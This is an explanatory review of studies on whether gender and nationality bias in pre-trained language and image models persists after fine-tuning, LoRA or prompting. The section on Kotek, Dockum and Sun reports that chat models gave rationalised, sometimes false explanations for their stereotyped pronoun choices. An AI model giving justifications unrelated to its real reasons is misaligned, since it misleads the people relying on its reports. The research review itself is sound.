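| No pre-training | −0.08 | 0.93 | 80.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.29 | 0.90 | 78.6% |
| Uniform noise | 0.90 | 0.67 | 82.1% |
| SentDebias, multiplier of 50 | 0.87 | 0.96 | – |

The clearest result comes from the version that was not pre-trained on web text. After fine-tuning, it treated women worse than men in nearly the same set of occupations as the pre-trained version did. For this task, the biographies alone were enough to produce the pattern. Results from the word-list classifier in *Bias in Bios* had suggested the same three years earlier.

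The debiasing result is limited evidence because SentDebias reduced the size of the upstream bias but mostly kept its pattern across occupations. Even with the extreme multiplier of 50, the pattern correlated at 0.87 with the original, and the most female-associated occupations before debiasing were mostly still the most female-associated afterwards. SentDebias and the added noise also acted on word vectors and left the weights of the layers above them unchanged. A stereotype could have survived in those weights, much as it survived in the clusters that Gonen and Goldberg found in debiased word vectors.

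A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the gaps, since it would still be 1 if every gap had halved. For surgeons, the gap stayed about the same size at every level of debiasing, with the classifier about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a he/him biography as from a she/her one.

### The fine-tuning data predicts the bias, but rebalancing it does not help

In ordinary RoBERTa, upstream and downstream bias correlated across occupations at 0.43. Transfer could explain this, but Steed and colleagues offered another explanation: the web text and the biographies come from the same culture. If most surgeons in both are men, the two biases will run in the same direction even if neither causes the other.

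They used a regression to compare the explanations. It estimates how the downstream ratio varies with upstream bias and with the share of she/her biographies in each occupation, when the other is held constant:

log(downstream bias) = β₁ × upstream bias + β₂ × share of she/her biographies + adjustments for the model version and the test sentence

Across all the pre-trained versions, the coefficient for an occupation's share of she/her biographies, β₂, was 0.633. If one occupation's share is 10 percentage points higher than another's, the regression predicts a ratio 6.5% higher (e^0.0633 ≈ 1.065), for example 0.82 instead of 0.77. The coefficient for upstream bias, β₁, was only −0.018, and its sign is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Reducing upstream bias by 0.3, about as much as debiasing achieved for nurses, corresponds to a 0.5% change in the ratio.

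For unmodified RoBERTa, upstream bias alone explained just 3% of the variation, though its coefficient was positive, consistent with the hypothesis. Adding the share of she/her biographies as a second predictor raised the explained variation to 50% and turned the coefficient for upstream bias negative. Such sign changes are common when predictors overlap, as these two do, so the negative coefficient does not mean that a stereotyped base model helps women.

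In the fourth change, Steed and colleagues rebalanced the data to test whether unequal numbers of men and women in the biographies cause the gaps. The downstream bias hardly changed, and its correlation with the result from the unbalanced data was 0.94. If the regression described cause and effect, rebalancing would have had a large effect. For example, if 20% of surgeons' biographies used she/her, raising that share to 50% would increase the ratio from 0.77 to about 0.93 and remove most of the gap.

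This finding limits what the regression can show about cause. The regression compares different occupations, and those with many women differ from the rest in more than the number of biographies. People in those occupations may describe their work differently, and web text describes them differently too. The share of women can therefore predict the gaps without causing them. The regression also has less data than its 6,020 observations suggest, because these are repeated measurements of the same 28 occupations. The regression is good evidence against reading the 0.43 correlation as transfer, but it does not show that a developer can remove the bias by adding more women to the dataset.

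### Two sources, either of which may be enough

Rebalancing may have failed because it evens out the numbers of women and men without changing how their biographies are worded. If biographies of women surgeons mention teaching or patient care more often, a classifier may confuse these women with professors or nurses however many examples it sees. Alternatively, the pre-trained model may already associate some of the words in their biographies with other occupations. The experiment on biographies can't separate these explanations.

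The paper's other experiment comes closer. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and measured how often it wrongly flagged harmless comments that mention a group, such as gay people or Muslims. They then removed from the fine-tuning data every comment that mentioned any of 50 such groups. The pattern of false alarms still correlated at 0.93 with the original when the model was pre-trained, but only at 0.09 when it was not. The pre-trained version classified the word "gay" alone as toxic, an association that Steed and colleagues think it learned from insults on the web.

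In that task, pre-training supplied the bias when the fine-tuning data did not mention the groups, and a small number of mentions in the data produced it in a model with no pre-training. Removing only one source therefore achieved little. Researchers who change only the base model would conclude that pre-training doesn't matter, and those who change only the fine-tuning data might conclude the reverse. In a talk on the paper, Steed and colleagues concluded that a pre-trained model "does confer some prejudice" and recommended choosing data carefully at both stages.

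Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, ran a similar test for gender, repeating most of the biographies experiment with BERT-base. Downstream bias again stayed much the same when they altered the base model or rebalanced the data. They then used BERT's vectors to find the 75 words closest to "he" or "she", and deleted those words from the biographies. This reduced the gap in every occupation for the pre-trained model, and left almost no gap in a model without pre-training.

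So much of the bias comes from the wording of the biographies, which balancing the pronouns leaves unchanged. But the experiment doesn't rule out a contribution from pre-training. Baksi and colleagues chose which words to delete by their closeness to pronouns in BERT's own vectors, so the deletions removed the words through which BERT's gender associations could act. The gap was also smaller in the model without pre-training, which suggests that pre-training contributed to the bias.

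### Film reviews and the case for the pre-trained model

Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, reached the opposite conclusion from a different task. They fine-tuned classifiers on 25,000 film reviews from IMDB to judge whether a review is positive or negative. To test the classifiers, they took a separate set of reviews and made two versions of each, one with every gendered word male ("he", "actor", "father") and one with every gendered word female. A classifier scores each version from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and its bias on that review is the male version's score minus the female version's.

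The researchers trained 63 classifiers from seven pre-trained models of the BERT family. They trained some on the original reviews, some on reviews without gendered words, and some on a balanced set that contained each review in a male and a female version. They did this with each of three lists of gendered words, which ranged from five pairs of pronouns to 341 pairs of all kinds. Of the 63 classifiers, 57 had a statistically significant bias, 41 in favour of the male versions and 16 in favour of the female ones.

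If the bias came from the reviews, removing or balancing the gendered words should have reduced it. Jentzsch and Turan found that doing so had no considerable or consistent effect. The choice of pre-trained model made more difference. Classifiers built on DistilBERT had about half as much bias as those built on BERT or RoBERTa, while those built on ALBERT, another BERT variant, had about twice as much. Within each family, larger models had more bias. Jentzsch and Turan concluded that the bias probably came from the pre-trained models.

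The paper's conclusion fits the average size of the difference between the two versions, ignoring its direction. But the average that counts direction, which shows whether a classifier prefers one gender overall, often fell when the reviews were balanced. For RoBERTa-base with the longest word list, it fell from 0.0020 to 0.0000. All five classifiers that the paper names as having no significant bias were trained on balanced reviews. The fine-tuning data seems to have influenced the overall preference even where individual reviews still scored differently between the two versions.

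The effects are also very small. The average difference, ignoring direction, ranged from 0.0016 to 0.0172 on the scale from 0 to 1, and with thousands of reviews even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Some of the difference may not reflect gender bias, because replacing any words in a review can shift its score a little. The difference usually grew with the number of gendered words on the list, which both explanations would predict. A comparison with neutral replacements, such as "film" for "movie", could have told the two explanations apart.

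Jentzsch and Turan also did not measure bias in the pre-trained models before fine-tuning or train a classifier from random weights. They showed that the choice of base model affects the result, but not that a more stereotyped base model produces a more stereotyped application, since the seven models also differ in size and design.

Even so, both studies could be right about their own task. In the biographies, gender is closely linked to the correct answer, because most nurses are women and most surgeons are men. A model can learn that link from fine-tuning even if it did not learn it in pre-training. Whether a film is good has much less to do with gender, so a model learns less about gender from the reviews, and associations from pre-training can affect the result more. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found evidence for this in image models, where biases from pre-training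 could persist even when the fine-tuning data did not contain them. *From Global to Local* (2025) describes another study of image models that found an effect only when the fine-tuning data was scarce or biased. The two studies disagree about clean data, but both suggest that whether bias persists depends on what the model learns from the fine-tuning data.

### Small models of an earlier kind

The language models in these experiments are small by later standards. The film-review study used models with 11 million to 355 million weights, and GPT-3 has about 1,400 times as many weights as RoBERTa-base. Steed and colleagues also did not pre-train a model on altered text, so their study does not show what effect a less stereotyped corpus would have had.

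The kind of model tested matters as much as its size for interpreting these results. In these studies, BERT and related models only chose labels from a fixed list. A classifier with 28 possible labels can fail to label a female surgeon as a surgeon, but it doesn't write stories in which it could assume the surgeon is a man or describe her differently from her male colleagues. The studies therefore measured errors in classifying people and texts, mostly in English, and provide little evidence about stereotypes in generated writing.

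The method of adaptation further limits these findings. Steed and colleagues updated all of RoBERTa's weights on hundreds of thousands of labelled biographies, so the new data could overwrite what the model had learned before. Adapting a model with a few examples in a prompt leaves its weights unchanged, and *Bias after Prompting* (2025) later found strong correlations between upstream and downstream bias in larger models adapted this way. The finding that the base model hardly matters applies, at most, to applications whose developers retrain the whole model on a lot of data that already contains the stereotype.

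## Why the tests disagreed, 2022 to 2025

Early studies disagreed about whether a pre-trained model's bias mattered a lot, a little, or not at all after fine-tuning. They also differed in how they measured bias, how much of the model they retrained, and what their fine-tuning data contained, and later work examined each of these differences. The content of the fine-tuning data explains the most disagreement, although unreliable measures probably account for many of the cases where studies found no correlation.

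### A score depends on its sentences and word lists

Most tests of transfer correlate an upstream score with a downstream one, so they can miss a real effect if either score is a poor measure.

To compute an upstream score, researchers choose templates (sentences with a gap) and a list of words to put in them. For example, *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) reports that BERT gives "he" a probability of 0.615 as the missing first word of "... is a doctor". A score has to combine results from many jobs and sentences. The table below uses invented figures to show how much the word list can affect the score. Each figure is the percentage of the time a model prefers "he" to "she".

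| Occupation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 60% | 80% |
| Engineer | 90% | 75% |
| Nurse | 10% | 30% |
| Librarian | 45% | 20% |

Suppose the score is the figure for a stereotypically male job minus the figure for a stereotypically female one. With "doctor" and "librarian", model A scores 15 points and model B 60. With "engineer" and "nurse", A scores 80 and B 45. If an application built on B treats women worse than one built on A, the scores from the first pair of jobs predicted this correctly, while those from the second predicted the opposite.

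The choice of template can also make tests disagree. Delobelle and colleagues tested templates that other researchers had chosen because they seemed to carry no meaning of their own, such as "This is the ..." and "The ... is here". They drew 20 random sets of occupations and scored each set with a version of WEAT adapted to whole sentences. If the templates were neutral, the same sets should have scored as more biased in all of them. When the score used BERT's vector for the whole sentence, the correlations between scores from different templates were often weak and sometimes negative. Even "There is the ..." and "The ... is there", which contain the same words, produced scores with a slightly negative correlation. Using only the vector of the inserted word gave more consistent results.

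The same study fine-tuned five models on the biographies from *Bias in Bios* and compared their gender gaps with several upstream scores. Some scores correlated strongly with the gaps, and others much less. But with only five models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. The study is therefore better evidence that upstream measures disagree with each other than that bias fails to transfer.

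### Matching the two measures

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) made a larger comparison of 19 pre-trained models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*. They measured how differently each model associated women and men with pleasant and unpleasant words. For gender, the correlations between this score and four downstream measures of toxicity and sentiment ranged from −0.12 to 0.21.

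Unpleasant words are not always toxic, so the researchers replaced the word lists with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic words. The test's correlation with the toxicity of text that the models generated about women and men rose from 0.21 to 0.91. This is the strongest evidence that mismatched measures can hide a relationship.

With the new word lists, however, the correlation was strong only for text generated by models that had not been fine-tuned. For the other two toxicity measures, which came from models fine-tuned to detect toxic comments or hate speech, the correlations rose only to 0.04 and 0.17. The downstream scores also depended on the setup. In a small test, making GPT-2's word choice more random raised the share of sentences with negative sentiment from 4.6% to 15.6%.

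Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argue that a model's associations and its performance for different groups are separate properties, so measures of the two need not correlate. For instance, a model could associate doctors with men and still identify female and male doctors equally well from their biographies, if the biographies contain enough other evidence of their occupation.

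### Looking for gender inside the fine-tuned model

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, used a different kind of measure. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on biographies or coreference resolution, then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict gender from the model's internal representations. The fewer examples the probe needed to learn this, the higher the model's score for what they called gender extractability.

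In coreference resolution, extractability explained 82% of the variation in the models' gender gap on WinoBias, while an adapted version of WEAT explained 25%. The models fall into two groups. Those whose training data included gender-swapped copies of the sentences had low extractability and average gaps of about 2 points, while the rest had higher extractability and average gaps of about 7. The 82% is less impressive than it looks because any measure that separated these groups would explain much of the variation.

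For biographies, the measure mainly served to detect hidden bias. The researchers froze each fine-tuned model and retrained only its final classifier on the original, unbalanced biographies. The last two columns of the table show how strongly the gap in true positive rates correlated with the share of women in each occupation, before and after this retraining.

| Biographies used for fine-tuning | Gender extractability | Correlation before | Correlation after |
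|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by discarding some | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Balanced by repeating some | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Discarding biographies to balance the data seemed to work well, but most of the bias returned when the researchers retrained the classifier. The model's high extractability had been an early sign of this. Another team reusing the model for a different task could unknowingly bring the bias back. But extractability did not reliably predict the final level of bias. The version without gendered words had less than half the extractability of the version balanced by discarding, yet the two ended with almost the same correlation.

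Discarding biographies to balance the data worked at first, whereas Steed and colleagues found that balancing hardly helped. The results may differ because Steed and colleagues had already removed pronouns from their biographies. Balancing may mainly stop a classifier from treating "she" as evidence for certain jobs, in which case it would have little effect once the pronouns were gone.

Orgad and colleagues measured extractability after fine-tuning, so it is also not strictly an upstream measure. It can show that an application still holds information about gender, but not that the information came from pre-training. RoBERTa's extractability was 10.12 before fine-tuning on biographies, and ordinary fine-tuning more than halved it.

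*The Birth of Bias* (2022) tested causation more directly, using an LSTM, an older type of neural language model. The model stored gender information mainly in the vectors for its input words, and altering the bias in those vectors also changed the downstream bias.

Poor measures therefore explain some missing correlations, but not every negative result. Steed and colleagues found nearly the same pattern of gaps in a classifier with no pre-training, and that comparison does not use an upstream score.

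### Invented nationalities in news summaries

Another possible explanation is that bias survives better when adaptation leaves most of the original weights fixed.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, compared three methods using a bias about names and nationality, not gender. They took Wikipedia biographies that state a person's nationality and replaced the name with one from another country. In one biography, they changed the French sprinter Antoine Richard's name to Naoki Tsukahara but kept the description of him as a French champion. The summary generated by a system based on BART, a pre-trained language model, gave his birthplace as Tokyo.

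The researchers measured the upstream bias by having the pre-trained model complete sentences of the form "[Name] is a citizen of ...". BART gave the country associated with the name 71% of the time for Asian names and 14% for names from the Americas. Each country's score had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with how often the finished summariser invented that nationality. The correlation was 0.91 and 0.94 when the researchers fine-tuned BART on two other collections of news articles, although the errors became rarer.

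The table shows the percentage of summaries with an invented nationality for each adaptation method. An adapter is a small set of added layers that developers train while keeping the original weights fixed, much as in LoRA.

| Weights trained | Names from the Americas | European names | Asian names | African names | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.83 | 13.08 | 27.10 | 3.66 | 12.87 |
| Adapter | 2.06 | 8.14 | 12.76 | 1.37 | 6.71 |
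| Last layer | 0.71 | 3.04 | 11.58 | 1.03 | 4.55 |

Training every weight produced the most errors and training only the last layer the fewest, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. One likely reason is that the fine-tuning data, a set of BBC articles and one-sentence summaries called XSum, is known to make models add facts that are not in the article. A model that learns to do this more thoroughly has more chances to draw on its associations. Copying also leaves less room for added facts, and the last-layer version copied longer passages from the article, but the adapter version did not.

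Asian names led to the most errors in every version. Fine-tuning affected how often the model invented a nationality, while the pattern across countries followed the pre-trained model. The evidence is correlational because Ladhak and colleagues did not alter BART's associations. Some names may simply be easier to link to one country. The study did not test for similar gender errors, such as a summary that calls a doctor "he" when the article gives no gender.

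The study also shows why transfer may be easier to see in this kind of task. The upstream and downstream tests both measure which nationality the model associates with a name, and little in the articles and summaries would train the model out of that association.

### The dispute over low-rank adaptation

Two studies of LoRA, published in the same month, reached conflicting conclusions. In *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*, Das, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA tends to preserve harmful associations. They collected toxic or stereotyped completions from Llama-2 7B and OPT 1.3B, then fine-tuned both models on harmless replacements written by another model.

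Full fine-tuning removed most of the harmful completions on prompts about gender and sexual orientation, but LoRA at low ranks left most of them in place. The rank sets the size of the matrices LoRA adds, which limits how complex a change they can make. Given the prompt "She should work as a", the rank-2 version of OPT predicted the same words as the original model with nearly the same confidence. Higher ranks moved the predictions closer to those of the fully fine-tuned model.

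The experiments have several weaknesses. Each version had only one training run, and the same model wrote the replacements and scored the results. The study reports only one learning rate for this task, although LoRA often needs a higher one than full fine-tuning, so the low-rank versions may have kept their stereotypes because they learned little from the new data.

A second set of experiments, on classifying the sentiment of reviews and other sentences, gave less consistent results. With GPT-2 and balanced data from one dataset, the accuracy gap between groups was 17.4 points at rank 2 and 8.8 with full fine-tuning. With OPT on the same dataset, the gaps were 6.9 and 7.4. These groups were not women and men, so the results have little bearing on gender stereotypes.

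Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, found no consistent pattern of LoRA being less fair than full fine-tuning. They first made sure that LoRA could match full fine-tuning on each task, which removes the main objection to the other study. They also argued that a test of LoRA should not use training data designed to make the model fairer.

One gender test was translation into English from Turkish, whose third-person pronoun doesn't indicate gender. Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B were fine-tuned, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning, on translated sentences about people in stereotyped occupations. When the English training sentences used "he" and "she" equally often for each occupation, both models produced balanced translations with either method. When the training sentences followed the stereotype, so did the models' translations. Llama-2 was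 somewhat less stereotyped with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and Mistral was about the same with both. Once the LoRA rank was high enough for good translations, raising it further made little difference.

The balanced result is evidence against transfer, because any stereotype from pre-training no longer affected these translations. But the test sentences closely resembled the training sentences, so the models may have learned to balance pronouns in that type of sentence and still used stereotypes elsewhere.

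In another test, the models predicted whether the writers of 50,000 restaurant and business reviews were male or female. The reviews contained few clues to gender. Fine-tuning on them tended to reduce the bias of the original models, and LoRA did no worse than full fine-tuning. But the measured bias depended heavily on the form of the question. When the models had to answer yes or no, the fully fine-tuned Llama-2 chose "Yes" for over 99% of reviews, and the LoRA version chose "No" for 99%. If the question was whether the writer was male, these answers would look like extreme and opposite gender biases. Reversing the question did not change the answers, so the models were favouring a word rather than a gender.

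The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Das and colleagues show that a lightly trained LoRA model can keep a stereotype even when it is trained on data meant to remove it. Ding and colleagues show that LoRA need not be worse once the model has learned the task properly. Together with the results on nationality, these findings give little support to the idea that bias survives in proportion to the number of weights a developer leaves unchanged.

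### Why an association can survive clean data

Image models allow cleaner experiments on the fine-tuning data, because researchers can pre-train a small model with a known bias and then choose exactly which pictures it sees next. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* begins with a mathematical reason to expect transfer. Consider a simple classifier that multiplies an image's features x by weights w and converts the result into a probability σ(w·x). For an image with the correct label y, the gradient that training uses to update the weights is

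(σ(w·x) − y) × x

Every update is therefore a multiple of x. If a feature is zero in all the fine-tuning images, its weight never changes.

Suppose that a classifier for old and young faces has two features, wrinkles and maleness, with weights of 1 and 2. Its pre-training data contained many old men and young women, so it learned to use maleness as a sign of age. A developer then fine-tunes it on women only, with maleness always at 0. The weight for wrinkles might rise to 3, but the weight for maleness stays at 2, and the classifier will still tend to judge men as old. The fine-tuning data contains no link between gender and age, but it also contains nothing that could correct the one already there. (The numbers are invented, and the features of a real network are less neatly separated.)

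The paper tested this idea on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The researchers pre-trained a model on photographs in which older men and younger women were overrepresented, then fine-tuned it on equal numbers of old and young women. The fine-tuned model still tended to classify men as old and women as young, whether they retrained the whole network or only the last layer. The bias also remained when they used equal numbers of men and women in each age group and retrained only the last layer.

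A more artificial test separates the effect of the data from that of the method. The researchers added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a standard pre-training dataset, so that the model learned to associate the square with dogs. The association survived fine-tuning on pictures without squares, though it was weaker when they retrained the whole network. They then spread squares evenly across all the categories in the fine-tuning data, so that a square no longer indicated any particular category. This removed the bias when they retrained the whole network, but not when they retrained only the last layer.

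### Varying the bias at both stages

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, varied both the pre-training and the fine-tuning data. They pre-trained one model to tell men from women, which made its features strongly gendered, and three comparison models to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned every layer of each model to detect one of 11 other attributes in CelebA, using 1,024 images. They measured bias as the difference in false positives between women and men, for example in how often the model wrongly detected bags under the eyes.

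After fine-tuning, the gendered model was more biased than the most biased comparison model on four of the eleven attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes). The pre-trained bias tended to matter more if the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, and if it was harder to see than gender. In both cases, relying on gender helps the model more than learning to recognise the attribute itself.

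The amount of fine-tuning data also mattered. The gendered model and its comparison model became equally biased after about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. But in another test, on photographs of everyday objects, increasing the fine-tuning set from 1,000 to 10,000 images widened the difference between the two kinds of pre-trained model when the objects were strongly correlated with gender. Fine-tuning on more data with the same imbalance can reward a model for keeping its bias.

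Modest changes to the fine-tuning data often counteracted the pre-trained bias. In one case, the researchers raised a measure of the correlation between an attribute and gender from 20% to 30%, closer to the 50% at which women and men would have the attribute equally often. This cut the bias almost in half without reducing performance. Training from scratch on small datasets also gave less biased results, but much less accurate ones.

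Wang and Russakovsky suggest that the earlier study found more persistent bias because it froze most of the network. That fits the result for the yellow squares but not the result for women's faces, where the bias survived even when every layer was retrained. A better explanation for the faces is that the fine-tuning data contained no men. The two studies otherwise agree that retraining the whole network on data that contradicts the association can remove it.

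### Larger image models

These experiments used small models whose biases the researchers had mostly created themselves. CLIP is closer to the models that developers use. One of its networks turns a picture into a vector, another does the same for a caption, and training brings the vectors of matching pictures and captions closer together. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) points out that if the captions of men's pictures often mention crime, for example, CLIP will to some extent associate men with crime.

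*From Global to Local* looked for bias transfer in models that combine a version of CLIP with a language model. The researchers trained several such models and used several measures to compare their upstream and downstream biases on social attributes including gender and race. They found no consistent relationship. The upstream scores depended heavily on which images the researchers used, just as scores for text depend on the choice of templates and word lists.

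The study also offers a reason unrelated to measurement. Developers usually train the image part of such a system to work with a language model whose weights stay fixed, and this training made the different versions of CLIP more alike internally. If they all end up in nearly the same state, their earlier differences cannot predict much about the finished systems. Those systems could still be biased, since they could all converge on the same stereotype and the language model could add its own.

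Pre-training methods may matter too. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* found that models pre-trained on labelled images were more likely to keep their biases than models pre-trained without labels, whichever dataset they were fine-tuned on. Models fine-tuned on larger datasets were more likely to acquire new biased associations.

### When transfer appeared and when it did not

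The table compares the experiments that give the clearest answers.

| What the developer trained, and on what | Did bias from pre-training remain? | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network, faces of women only | Yes | *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* |
| Last layer, balanced faces of women and men | Yes | *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* |
| Whole network, yellow squares in every category | No | *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* |
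| Whole network, 1,024 faces | For 4 of 11 attributes | Wang and Russakovsky |
| Whole network or a small part, news summaries | Yes, for nationality | Ladhak and colleagues |
| Whole network or LoRA, balanced translations | No | Ding and colleagues |

Bias from pre-training tended to remain when the fine-tuning data did not counter it, whether because the data was scarce, rewarded the same association, or lacked cases that contradicted it. The bias tended to disappear when the data contained enough contrary examples and training could change the parts of the model that held the association. If the fine-tuning data is itself strongly biased, as the biographies are, the application may be biased regardless of any bias in the pre-trained model.

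These conditions suggest which language applications are most at risk. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model to summarise letters that rarely mention a doctor's gender. Even if the letters contain no gender stereotypes, they would do little to correct the model's tendency to call doctors "he". This prediction is based on results from image models and from a bias about nationality. None of the experiments in the table changed a language model's associations between gender and occupations before fine-tuning it. Mismatched measures are easier to avoid, and later studies of prompting avoided them by using the same measure before and after adaptation.

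## Applications built by prompting alone, 2023 to 2025

Most of the evidence against transfer came from models that researchers had retrained on large sets of labelled examples. By 2023 many developers were instead writing instructions for a finished chat model, often one whose weights they could not access. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the makers of 86 systems in production or pilot use. The systems were agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over several steps, and 70% relied on prompting off-the-shelf models. The researchers' professional networks were probably overrepresented among the participants, so the figure is not an estimate for all AI applications.

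Because prompting leaves the weights unchanged, the negative results on fine-tuning say little about prompted applications, and researchers had to test these separately.

### Fifteen ambiguous sentences

Kotek, Dockum and Sun tested four chat models from 2023, which they did not name, on sentences such as "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late for the morning shift". They wrote new sentences because WinoBias, the pronoun test from 2018, was public and so was probably in the models' training data. Each of the 15 sentences had four versions, with the two jobs in either order and with "he" or "she". A single version would show little, because a model might match "she" to the nurse for reasons unrelated to gender. The table shows which answers different ways of choosing would produce across the four versions.

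| Sentence | Follows the stereotype | Always picks the subject | Always picks the object | Always picks the less powerful person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late | Nurse | Doctor | Nurse | Nurse |
| The nurse phoned the doctor because she was late | Nurse | Nurse | Doctor | Nurse |
| The doctor phoned the nurse because he was late | Doctor | Doctor | Nurse | Nurse |
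| The nurse phoned the doctor because he was late | Doctor | Nurse | Doctor | Nurse |

The answers mostly fitted the first pattern. On average, the models were 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female occupation when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male one when the pronoun was "he". The order of the two occupations made no significant difference.

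When Kotek, Dockum and Sun added names, as in "John, the nurse, phoned Mary, the doctor, because she was late", the models' answers matched the gender of the name 97% to 99% of the time, even though half of these sentences went against the stereotype. The models therefore seem to have used occupation as a clue to gender mainly when the sentence contained no better one.

Their choices also matched people's ratings of how masculine or feminine each job seems more closely than they matched US labour statistics. For "he", Kendall's tau was 0.67 with the ratings and 0.50 with the statistics. For "she", the two were nearly equal, at 0.49 and 0.46. The models exaggerated the stereotype only for women, choosing stereotypically male jobs for "she" less often than expected and stereotypically female jobs more often.

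After each answer, the researchers asked whether the pronoun could refer to the other person instead. Three of the models mostly answered yes, while the fourth answered no 72% of the time. The explanations that came with these replies were often wrong. About a fifth relied on grammar, although grammar allows both readings of these sentences. In one sentence, a teaching assistant reminds a professor that "he" or "she" can't go home until the grading is done. A model chose the professor for "he" and the teaching assistant for "she". It explained both choices by stating that the pronoun refers to the closest noun, although the closest noun is "professor" in both versions.

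Other explanations stated the stereotype openly, such as one that called the nurse "the only female person mentioned in the sentence". Each model gave such explanations in roughly 5% to 15% of cases. Kotek, Dockum and Sun concluded that the models were rationalising their choices. A developer who asks a model to justify its answers may therefore get a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the answer.

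*ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to a real product. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote 640 short texts by human writers, either as journalism or to be funnier. If the original used "he" or "she", the models got the gender wrong less than 5% of the time. If it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gender, typically "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse. In one rewrite, a social worker of unstated gender became "the nice lady". With neutral terms such as "healthcare worker", the models chose "he" more often than "she".

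Neither study compared a model before and after adaptation, so they show stereotypes in prompted applications without showing where those came from.

### One measure before and after prompting

Researchers at Apple made that comparison in *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024) and extended it in *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025). Both studies used Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion weights, Falcon with 40 billion and Mistral with 7 billion. All four models predict the next word, unlike BERT, which fills in missing words.

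The researchers gave each model the WinoBias sentences in several formats. One of their illustrations is "The flutist asked the drummer if she liked the composition". In the upstream test, the model continues the text "The pronoun 'she' refers to the". In the prompted test, it gets an instruction, the sentence, and a multiple-choice question with the options "The flutist", "The drummer" and "Unknown", in random order. A third format adds three worked examples before the question.

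Both studies use one measure, selection bias, for every format. For an occupation o, it is

Selection bias(o) = how often the model chooses o when the pronoun is male − how often it chooses o when the pronoun is female

In a hypothetical example, a model chooses "doctor" in 80% of the relevant sentences with "he" and 50% of those with "she", so its selection bias for doctors is +30 points. It chooses "nurse" in 20% of the relevant sentences with "he" and 60% of those with "she", so its selection bias for nurses is −40 points. Aggregate selection bias is the average size of these figures across all 40 occupations, ignoring the signs so that opposite biases don't cancel out. For these two occupations, it would be 35 points. A model unaffected by gender stereotypes would score 0.

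Selection bias measures stereotype but not skew. The test sentence supplies the pronoun, so the measure cannot show whether a model would generate "he" or "she" more often on its own.

To measure transfer, the researchers correlated each occupation's selection bias in the upstream test with its selection bias in the prompted test, across 40 occupations. The table gives the results, except for Mistral's aggregate score for the plain prompt. The papers print the same figures for that score as for Llama 3 8B, to two decimal places, which is probably a copying error.

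| Model | Upstream selection bias | With a plain prompt | With three examples | Correlation, plain prompt | Correlation, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.87% | 27.79% | 25.72% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21.96% | 9.88% | 11.18% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.46% | 28.23% | 27.07% | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.06% | – | 29.15% | 0.98 | 0.98 |

These correlations are far stronger than those in the fine-tuning studies, where Steed and colleagues got 0.43 for RoBERTa. Using one measure removes the problem of mismatched scores, but it also makes a high correlation easier to obtain. The upstream test is itself a kind of prompt, and in both tests a model with the same weights is given the same sentence and has to identify whom the pronoun refers to. The correlation shows that the model's associations depend little on how the question is worded, but not that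 they predict what happens in a different task, such as ranking job applicants.

### What a correlation of 0.94 leaves out

A correlation does not measure the size of the bias, so it can stay high while the bias shrinks. A plain multiple-choice prompt cut Llama 3 70B's aggregate selection bias from 21.96% to 9.88%, while the correlation was 0.94. The occupations stayed in much the same order, from those the model associated most with men to those it associated most with women, but the differences between them shrank. Falcon's correlation was similar, at 0.97, but its bias barely changed.

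The reduction in Llama 3 70B came mostly from ambiguous sentences, where selection bias fell from 38.37% to 17.09%. The "Unknown" option may explain this. A model completing "The pronoun 'she' refers to the" is likely to name someone, whereas the multiple-choice question includes an answer that names no one. If so, the prompt mainly gave the model an alternative to acting on the association, rather than reducing the association itself. An application maker could likewise allow "not stated" as an answer wherever a form or summary asks for gender.

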